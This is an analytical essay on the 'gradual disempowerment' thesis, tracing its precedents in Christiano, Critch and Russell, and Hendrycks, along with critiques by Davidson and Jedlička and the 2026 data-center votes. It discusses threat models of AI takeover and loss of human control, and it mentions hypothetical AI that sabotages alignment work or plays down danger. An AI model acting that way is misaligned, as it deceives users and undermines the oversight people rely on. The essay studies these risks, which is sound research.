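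The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues admitted that the harm was small, but offered Sydney as a pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. However, it first spread because people found it fascinating, and developers now usually adjust their products to prevent such behavior, so people still had most of the influence over its spread.

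A separate worry is that AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them, even if it only tried to please its audience. Societies slowly learned to recognize spam and online propaganda, a process the paper compares to growing antibodies.

Relative disempowerment would make human culture less influential without making it appear to decline. Kulveit and colleagues compared this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, people would no longer understand most of the culture around them, or would mainly be its targets.

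Tom Davidson, who researches AI and the concentration of power, was not convinced. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that people who kept their money would still decide which cultural products to pay for, and that others would see people exploited by AI doing badly and copy those who were flourishing. This would probably limit harm that is easy to see. It would help less if culture changed what people regard as flourishing, and *Gradual Disempowerment* had already noted that our culture shapes much of what we want.

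### States that don't need taxpayers, soldiers or officials

Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, military service and administration. Kulveit and colleagues cited the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence drove states to become more responsive. They also pointed to South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law.

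A government that depends on soldiers and police can't treat them, or the communities they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would remove both checks if the government could reliably control them, and AI surveillance could identify protests before they grew. Revolution, which has been the last resort of people with no other influence, might then become impossible.

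Elections could continue through all of this. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they might ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law was. Citizens might find the law too complicated to understand or challenge without AI of their own.

Some countries already come close to the situation the paper describes. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments get their income from a resource, usually oil, instead of from taxes on their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues mentioned them only briefly, but three months later Drago and Laine (2025) made them central to a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*.

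### What happened in the oil states

The "resource curse" is the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expected a similar "intelligence curse," in which powerful organizations lose their incentive to invest in people once they get their income from AI.

Suppose a government spends $10,000 on training a worker, which raises the worker's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $15,000, so the training pays for itself. If competition from AI cuts the rise in earnings to $20,000, the government gets back only $6,000. It may still pay for the training, because voters want it or because education is good in itself, but it will lose $4,000 on each worker it trains.

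Oil states have behaved very differently from one another, though. Drago and Laine quoted Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money.

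Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. This did little to reassure Drago and Laine, because a ruler who gives in to a threat still has an incentive to neglect people and can go back on the bargain once the threat fades. Drago and Laine also expected AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolt hopeless.

Norway is a happier case, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and a population among the best off in the world. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cited research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not. This finding seems more encouraging for today's democracies than Drago and Laine allowed. They stressed that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that AI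 would reduce a state's need for its people more than oil does, since an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks and expects its oil to run out.

Drago and Laine also suggested watching where governments get their revenue. They would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if taxes on AI and the companies that use it came to dominate as oil does in Norway and Saudi Arabia, where it provides about 30% and 75% of government revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway is a reason for caution, because a high share shows only that a government *could* neglect its people.

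The two works differ over who is in danger. Drago and Laine wrote mostly about ordinary people losing out to companies, governments and the owners of AI. They wanted developers to build tools that make workers more useful and to give everyone access to AI. Kulveit and colleagues thought the people at the top might eventually lose control too.

### Why redistribution moves the problem

Kulveit and colleagues agreed that taxing the machines and sharing out the money could ease the loss of wages, but they thought it would shift the burden onto the state.

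If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen $30,000 a year, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would lose their economic power over the state. Before the change, citizens who were angry with the government could cost it money by stopping work or refusing to pay taxes. Afterwards, a strike would cost it nothing, because its revenue would no longer come from people's work. The government would also gain economic power over citizens when it needed them least, because it could threaten to withhold the $30,000.

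Other remedies can backfire in the same way. A state strong enough to protect people from manipulative AI content could also decide what they read. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would make it more dependent on public opinion, which AI might be shaping.

In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit described hearing these answers one after another. People who worried about wages trusted the state to help, and people who worried about the state trusted culture and democracy. Human work was losing its value in the economy, the state and culture at once, so each remedy, though reasonable by itself, relied on a system that was also getting weaker.

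The systems also don't naturally correct one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing people could use their profits the same way, and would have a stronger motive to do so.

This is a good argument against relying on redistribution alone, but not against redistributing at all. The form of redistribution also matters, because a government can cancel a yearly payment more easily than it can take back shares that people own outright, though owners still depend on the state to enforce their rights.

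Kulveit and colleagues proposed several measures, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI can own, and building AI delegates to advocate for the people they represent. They expected limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have a strong reason to get around limits that cost them a lot. They wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

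### Would the people in charge lose power too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepted much of this for ordinary citizens but doubted that it would happen to everyone. If wages vanish, income goes to the people who own the machines. Competition might push these owners to let AI run their businesses without supervision, but it gives them no reason to give up ownership. Davidson thought extreme power in the hands of a few people was more likely. Like Shulman in the debate over Critch's production web, Davidson expected the few people in charge to strike a bargain if truthful AI advisers warned them. Davidson guessed that disempowerment of all humans, with AI alignment solved, was about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

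The paper's best reply is that people can own something without controlling it. It cites the blogger Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and political connections but lost ground to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were human, so the example shows only that existing wealth doesn't guarantee influence in a new economy. The British monarchy is a slightly better example, because laws still pass in the king's name although he has almost no say in them.

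Even if Davidson is right that a few people would end up in charge, most people would still lose their influence, which is bad in itself. The disagreement affects what to do about it, because watching the most powerful people closely would help only if they end up in charge.

Davidson also suggested that society could deal with the problems as they appeared, since they would appear slowly, and that AI might help. That would be sensible if people's ability to respond stayed the same in the meantime, but the paper's central claim is that it would shrink. British kings, moreover, did not give up their power peacefully. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and a later king fled the country.

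### Jedlička on resistance

Jedlička found open conflict of this kind missing from the gradual scenarios. In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička objected that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, included only feedback that makes things worse. But voters angered by layoffs, for example, may elect a government that restricts the technology.

People respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A rumor can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička suggested that whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Resistance could therefore begin long before AI can replace most workers. If it became strong enough to redirect AI development, Jedlička would call it a "social singularity", a break in the history of society that people bring about because they expect one in technology.

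The historical cases include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Recent cases include hunger strikes against AI development and Hollywood writers' 2023 campaign for rules on its use. Jedlička imagined a future split between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or companions depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost their work or freedom to it.

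Jedlička also doubted that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Different institutions should produce different results, some much better than others.

Kulveit and colleagues don't seem to have replied, but their paper contains a partial answer. They argued that AI would help governments prevent revolt. They also feared that countries that gave up some of the benefits of AI to protect their people would fall behind. The most powerful economies might then be the ones where people had the least power. Differences between countries would therefore help only if the careful ones could keep up.

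The historical cases offer less reassurance than Jedlička's argument requires. Jedlička acknowledged that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and power looms stayed in use. The writers did better, but they could stop production by refusing to work, which a strike would not do if studios could make films without them. Timing therefore matters a good deal, since people who resist while others still need them have far more bargaining power than people who wait.

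Jedlička didn't claim to have disproved the scenarios, and accepted that events might follow them for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government might crush the unrest and end up stronger. But Jedlička is right that anyone who forecasts that nobody will fight back needs to explain why.

### The votes against data centers

American voters supplied some evidence three months later, in the elections of November 2026, when 41 local measures to restrict data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, were on ballots in ten states. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reported that the industry lost every contest except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) put Harwood's population at under a thousand and counted slightly more successful restrictions,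 44. Some measures banned data centers, while others only paused construction or advised officials to act.

Technology companies and their allies lost these contests despite outspending local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate reported in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The estimate came from a group that opposes data centers, but even a much smaller gap would count against the idea that economic power simply turns into political power.

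Opposition also predated the vote. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reported that more than 500 places had already banned or paused data centers. State lawmakers had introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, which also reported that only 26% of voters felt positive about AI.

Politicians noticed voters' opposition to data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but before the election he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that he still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium. Jedlička argued that the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of corrective feedback.

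It is less clear what the voters were correcting. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) described an August survey in which 65% of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities. When researchers asked for reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Many opponents might also have voted against a noisy factory that used as much water and power.

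A data center is one of the few parts of AI that a town can vote on. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings stood for people's fear "about being replaced by AI". In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though the economy and the cost of living ranked higher.

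The results weaken any version of the argument in which people fail to notice what AI is doing or accept it passively, but they do less damage to the claim about implicit alignment. The people who voted in November still do most of the country's work and pay much of its tax, so the election showed that votes can restrain AI companies while people are still needed, which Kulveit and colleagues never denied. The measures also did not stop employers from replacing staff with AI or government offices from using it to make decisions.

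Their effect on the industry may also be limited. Analysts cited by Free Press Journal expected tighter regulation more than broad bans, and thought developers might simply move their projects to other states. Losing Texas would hurt developers more than losing a small town, since the state accounts for about a quarter of the American data center capacity due to open by 2030. But if developers can build elsewhere, residents of the places that turned them away will have less noise and perhaps lower bills, while their economy will still run on the same AI.

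## Which claims of 2025 had been made before

November's votes bear on whether the 2025 argument is right, but not on whether it was new. That depends on what counts as having made the argument before. An earlier writer might have reached the same conclusion, described the same mechanism or proposed the same remedy, and could have done any one of these without the others. For example, the first half of Christiano's essay and the 2025 paper both end with people alive but no longer in charge. In Christiano's essay this happens because machines pursue bad measures of what people want, which better measures would fix. They would not fix the problem in the 2025 paper, where people lose control because institutions stop depending on them.

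Two people can have the same idea independently, so a resemblance between their claims doesn't prove influence. Citations and shared authors are better evidence of it.

### Seven claims and five earlier works

The table compares seven claims from the 2025 paper with the five main earlier works. "Stated" means the earlier work makes the claim about a lasting catastrophe for humanity as a whole. "Partial" means it makes the claim about something narrower, or only implies it.

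| Claim of 2025 | Christiano | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI need not leap ahead suddenly | Stated: he doubted that AI would take its makers by surprise | Partial: better data processing could upset nuclear deterrence | Stated: change comes "so gradually that collective action against it is difficult" | Stated: AI agents "progressively proliferate" | Stated: ordinary harms pile up |
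| AI need not plot against people | Stated: in the first half, systems only chase scores | Partial: narrower harms can occur "even if no accidents take place" | Stated: companies' software copies the aims of human managers | Stated: AIs "would only be doing what we told them to do" | Stated: fraud, surveillance and job losses prepare the collapse |
| Those who hold back lose | Stated: states that slow down fall behind | Partial: faster enemy weapons put pressure on armies | Stated: companies that keep workers "quickly fall behind" | Stated: those who resist "will simply be outcompeted" | Absent: competition doesn't drive the decline |
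| Institutions serve people because they need them | Absent: the trouble is bad measures | Absent: job losses appear only in a list of examples | Partial: no "production- or consumption-driven incentive" to protect people | Partial: reciprocity lasts only while "humans can benefit AIs" | Absent: institutions fail because harms damage them |
| Culture and the state drift as well as the economy | Partial: policing and lawmaking drift, but culture gets little attention | Partial: AI may shift "political, social and economic structures" | Partial: separate stories cover trust and diplomacy | Partial: harmful ideas spread and politics polarizes | Partial: public debate and democracy break down |
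| Drift in one system spreads to others | Partial: automated systems fail one after another | Absent: the feedback is between AI and incentives | Partial: oil and tobacco companies obstruct regulators | Absent: the feedback is between selfish AI and weaker control | Stated: disruption spreads between the economy, politics and the military |
| Aligning each AI is not enough | Absent: he assumes that alignment has failed | Partial: technical changes "are not sufficient by themselves" | Stated: misalignment is "not the only source" of extinction risk | Stated: "steering an AI agent is not the same as steering the system" | Partial: much of the harm comes from how people use AI |

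By the end of 2024, other writers had made five of the seven claims in full. Critch and Russell had made four of them, and Hendrycks had made the same four. Nobody had fully stated that institutions serve people because the institutions need them, or that culture and the state would drift along with the economy. Both of these claims had partial precedents, so the originality of "Gradual Disempowerment" depends on how much those precedents count.

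### Why institutions serve people

Critch and Russell came closest to the idea of implicit alignment. They noted that many colonies at first depended on a home nation and later became independent enough to revolt, and they asked whether an AI industry might do the same. They also pointed to algal blooms, which live on sunlight and materials from the sea and sometimes poison swimmers. A bloom gets nothing from swimmers, so it loses nothing by harming them, and an automated industry that supplied itself would be in much the same position with people.

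If automated companies have no incentive to protect people because they don't need them as workers or customers, then companies that do need people already have such an incentive. This is the same idea as implicit alignment, but applied only to the economy. Unlike the 2025 argument, it gives no reason to expect a government to neglect citizens it no longer needs.

Hendrycks made a similar argument about individual agents. Besides his argument about reciprocity, he noted that selfish people today depend heavily on others to get what they want, and that AIs eventually might not. In his conclusion he made a claim that would fit easily into the 2025 paper, that as people become less necessary for getting tasks done, "eventually nothing will really depend on us."

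But Hendrycks was describing the evolution of machines. He contrasted evolution with technology and government because it "can go on without us". So he assumed that government would always need people, which Kulveit and colleagues came to doubt.

Hendrycks's worry wouldn't apply to a tax office staffed entirely by obedient AIs, because none of them would be selfish or turn against a person who had stopped being useful. But the office could still raise all its revenue from a few automated companies and lose any reason to care whether ordinary citizens had an income worth taxing.

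### Culture, the state and how they affect each other

In "The Corrupt Mediator", one of Critch and Russell's lesser-known stories, a company sells software that helps neighboring states negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns from how much people use it, so it becomes good at settling small disputes that trouble individual officials. It also makes the agreements between the states more and more complicated, until the states can't conduct foreign affairs without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more common.

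In the mediator story, AI does lead a state astray, but the cause is a badly chosen reward in one product. The company could fix it by rewarding the software for lasting agreements instead of heavy use. Changing a product wouldn't fix the drift that Kulveit and colleagues feared, because it wouldn't make a state need taxpayers and soldiers again. Critch and Russell also didn't connect the mediator story to the production web or to the story of the email assistant that teaches people to distrust one another. They treated trouble in the economy, diplomacy and private life as separate ways for things to go wrong.

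Hendrycks had already stressed the main part of the 2025 claim about culture, that memes can flourish while harming the people who hold them. He used "meme" in its original sense, for an idea that spreads from mind to mind as a gene spreads through a population. Nazism, for example, was supposed to benefit Germans but drove a war in which millions of them died. He added that social media can spread ideas that endanger teenagers' lives.

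In these examples, people still carry the ideas. Kulveit and colleagues added that machines could keep an idea going even if it ruined the people who held it. Davidson called this "a great point" in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

The claim that drift spreads between systems is the hardest to judge. Critch and Russell described oil and tobacco companies using their position to obstruct regulation, and expected an unchecked AI industry to do this much faster. That covers the economy's influence on the state, but not culture's influence on either or the state's influence on culture.

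Kasirzadeh covered more of the connections, and the table gives her full credit. However, her account describes how damage spreads, while the 2025 account describes a spreading loss of human influence, which can pass between institutions that are working well. For example, a highly profitable AI company might pay for a campaign to relax the rules on automation, and an efficient legislature might then relax them, without any breakdown for Kasirzadeh's monitors to report.

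### Different reasons why aligned AI might not be enough

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the narrowest version of this claim, about engineers at Uber whose employer gave them reasons to take risks. Critch and Russell extended it to human extinction, arguing that well-designed systems could still interact badly or fall into the wrong hands.

Hendrycks borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose model of housing showed that a community can become highly segregated even if all its members want some diversity. Each household responds to its neighbors' moves, and together they produce a result that none of them wanted. Hendrycks thought that AIs with a shared goal might defeat that goal in the same way.

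In the 2025 argument, the AIs can cooperate flawlessly. One of the authors explained this in the comments under Kulveit and colleagues' online post presenting the paper. The author wrote that most AI works for companies, states and other structures that try to preserve themselves, and that these structures are much less aligned with people than they appear to be. AI aligned with those structures is therefore likely to leave people with less power.

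The two mechanisms need different responses. Helping AIs coordinate would ease the problem Hendrycks describes, but it could worsen the one described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because a ministry whose software coordinates well needs human officials even less.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also seems to make this claim more firmly than its authors do in conversation. In another reply in the same discussion, they granted that there was "a chance" that aligning AI with its designers' intentions would be enough. They summarized the paper as arguing that, without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation, long-lasting technological unemployment would make civilization serve people worse and worse. That version is easier to defend but also closer to what Christiano had written six years earlier.

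### Remedies that were already on offer

Writers who disagreed about the mechanism often recommended similar measures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted new norms and institutions, which they said would require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and enough political power to punish anyone who crossed them. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals to require human oversight and limit what AI can own would need all four.

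Critch and Russell had already proposed an institution to check whether people could still redirect the algorithmic economy. They also outlined research on AI mediators. In one experiment they suggested, Alice knows the goal of a video game but can't play it, while Bob can play but doesn't know the goal. An AI suggests messages for Alice to send to Bob, so that writing them takes her less effort. Critch and Russell hoped later versions could help people with different goals reach agreements. Such a mediator is similar to the AI delegates of 2025, except that it works for both sides instead of one.

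They also saw a danger in using a mediator, which may be able to close a deal that looks good to both sides but is bad for Bob in a way he can't recognize. If the mediator refuses to suggest such deals, Bob may leave the negotiation. A delegate working only for Bob could warn him if it were as capable as Alice's. So the 2025 proposal avoids part of the problem but makes the outcome depend on who can afford the better delegate.

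Hendrycks's advice not to give AIs rights for several decades also resembles the proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to restrict what AIs can own. Hendrycks wanted humans to keep the power to switch AIs off, whereas the proposal was meant to keep wealth in human hands. A law against AI property would serve that second purpose, but not necessarily Hendrycks's.

The most striking precedent is a suggestion Hendrycks made almost in passing, that developers might program AIs to function properly only if people were doing well, which would make humans valuable to them. This would deliberately rebuild implicit alignment after it had disappeared. He expected it to help for a while at best, because evolution might eventually get around such an "artificial imposition". The 2025 paper raises similar doubts about limits on AI, so both the hope and the doubt on this point predate it.

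### Citations, shared authors and older ideas

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged earlier work by Christiano, Hendrycks and Kasirzadeh, and wrote that one of the risks in Critch and Russell's taxonomy "matches ours". The production web is the closest match, but "matches" overstates the overlap, since Critch and Russell's argument covers mainly the economy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* described at least one of its predecessors inaccurately. It credited Christiano with arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but a reader commented under Kulveit and colleagues' post that Christiano's essay includes a sudden disempowerment. The second half of the essay does describe one, so the paper drew on only the first half.

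The link through authors is stronger. David Krueger, one of the six authors in 2025, had written the 2020 research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) with Critch. ARCHES sorted the problem of handing work to AI by the number of people and AI systems involved. It included the economic displacement of humans and human enfeeblement among the conditions that could make AI more dangerous.

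Critch and Russell used the same scheme in 2023. "Single/single delegation" is one person relying on one AI system, and "multi/multi delegation" is many people relying on many systems, which may undo one another's work. Much of the argument among readers of the 2025 paper was about whether "single-single alignment" would be enough, so the 2020 vocabulary shaped the debate as well as the paper.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's influence is easier to trace through other writers. Critch and Russell cited them when introducing diffusion of responsibility, and Kulveit and colleagues cited Critch and Russell. Krueger, who later co-authored the 2025 paper, also argued in a 2023 post that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. He was already thinking in the terms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had introduced, although the 2025 paper mostly uses the language of systems and incentives.

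The paper also names some older precursors. Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks already contains the conclusion, since one of his "whimpers" is a civilization in which evolution gradually erodes core values. Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of 2016 is an early version of the production web.

The third is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, also from 2016, which imagines an economy run by software copies of human brains. The copies do nearly all the work, and competition drives their wages down to what it costs to run them. Ordinary humans retire and live on their investments, if they have any. Hanson therefore distinguished income from work from income from ownership nine years before Davidson objected that people who lose their wages need not lose their wealth.

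Critch and Russell looked back further, to the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 newspaper piece "Darwin among the Machines". Butler imagined machines evolving as animals do and people gradually coming to serve them, until humans were to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He described a slow failure with no sudden takeover, but did not explain why anyone would allow it to happen. Most of the work since 2019 has gone into explaining that.

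### What the 2025 paper left out

Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on neither Hendrycks's selfish agents nor the influence-seeking systems in the second half of Christiano's essay. This makes it harder to dismiss, because a reader who doubts that AI will ever scheme can still accept it. But leaving them out also left the link between gradual disempowerment and AI takeover undeveloped. One of the authors admitted this in the comments under their post, and said that much of the subject's appeal was that gradual disempowerment might make a takeover more likely, as races between developers do.

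"Gradual Disempowerment" also left out Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example, the danger that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Implicit alignment would offer little protection against this, because two governments that need their people could still go to war out of fear of each other.

The paper also omits deliberate seizures of power. When a reader raised this, one of the authors replied that perhaps it should have included them, but that slow change makes them harder to distinguish from other gains in power. A founder who expands a company to avoid being outcompeted may end up with as much power as one who wanted it from the beginning. The author asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab. The answer affects the remedy, because laws against coups would not stop a founder who was only trying to keep up with competitors.

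### What readers thought was new

Several readers saw the paper as a continuation of earlier work. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes it as providing "further grounding" for Christiano's prediction of a whimper. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that he had tried calling the same difficulty "the Phase 2 problem". In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, and Phase 2 is what they face if they succeed. His earlier name for the problem suggests that the idea was circulating before the paper gave it a lasting one.

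Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) mostly compared their thesis with a different tradition. *Position*, a version of their paper published at a leading machine learning conference, contrasts gradual disempowerment with the "abrupt takeover scenarios" common in AI safety. The thesis looks new compared with those scenarios, but less so compared with Critch's production web.

A reader of the original post made this complaint more sharply, doubting that anything like the paper's scenario would follow if alignment were solved cheaply. They added that Christiano and another commenter had already made this objection "in response to a post making a similar claim". The post was almost certainly Critch's from 2021, where Christiano had asked why a loyal company would harm its own shareholders. One author replied that an answer to "something slightly different" wasn't very relevant. But in another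 reply, the authors called the objection obvious and said that the paper hadn't directly addressed it, so the main question left unanswered in 2021 was still open in 2025.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter described two competing groups. Group A lets its AI do whatever gains the most power, while group B insists that its humans stay in charge. The commenter predicted that A would survive but its humans would lose control. The skeptical reader asked why the weaker group couldn't survive too, and suggested that the main disagreement was over whether keeping humans in charge puts a group at a one-time disadvantage or a permanent one.

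Suppose the two groups start with equal resources. If staying in charge takes a fifth of B's resources once, and both groups then grow at the same rate, B's share of the total falls from 50% to 44% and stays there. If it instead slows B's growth from 10% a year to 8%, B's share falls to 29% after 50 years and 14% after 100. People could live with the first result indefinitely, but the second gets worse for as long as the competition lasts.

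Setting up good oversight might be a one-time burden, but waiting for people to make decisions is more likely to be a lasting one, because machines will keep getting faster and people won't. An estimate of either burden would be more useful than another story, but nobody in the discussion offered one.

Another complaint was that the process itself was not new. One reader argued that bureaucracies and corporations had long been taking power from ordinary people, and that people had benefited even though these systems were never well aligned with them. Another commenter replied that bureaucracies and corporations have so far needed to keep some people "happy and healthy enough to actually run them". One of the paper's authors added that a bureaucracy can do only what humans can think of and human staff are willing to carry out. To explain what made AI different, the paper's defenders therefore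 relied on implicit alignment, the claim with the fewest precedents in the table.

Davidson gave the fullest assessment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He considered gradual disempowerment a useful way of looking at misaligned AI and the concentration of power, but not an important separate risk. He did find one version distinct and interesting, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He compared it to Christiano's "whimper" scenario with rather better alignment.

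He did credit the paper with "a novel mechanism" for concentrating power, in which economic, political and cultural losses could feed one another until a small elite controlled everything, even if nobody in it had set out to take control. Davidson also sketched how culture might contribute to everyone losing power. In his scenario, businesses that use slightly misaligned AI grow faster than those that don't, and their owners come to believe whatever justifies using it, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that AI deserves to pursue its own goals. They prefer AI that plays down the danger, and developers supply it. People who see the problem must either use the same systems or fall behind. The scenario includes Dafoe's competition and Critch's successionists, but in Davidson's version the competition partly produces the beliefs.

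Davidson doubted that AI would stay in this middle state for long, because he expected developers to set millions of very fast AI systems to work on alignment. Systems that were reasonably well aligned would help to improve their successors, and the problem would shrink. Badly aligned systems might sabotage the work, and the problem would then become the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He allowed for exceptions, such as AI that isn't motivated to solve the problem but doesn't obstruct people who try, or a society that knows how to make AI truthful and chooses not to.

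This objection is weaker against the claim about institutions. A state can stop needing its citizens however well or badly its AI is aligned, and better alignment research wouldn't make it need them again. Better-aligned AI might still give officials honest advice about what was happening, but this would help citizens only if the officials wanted to act on it.
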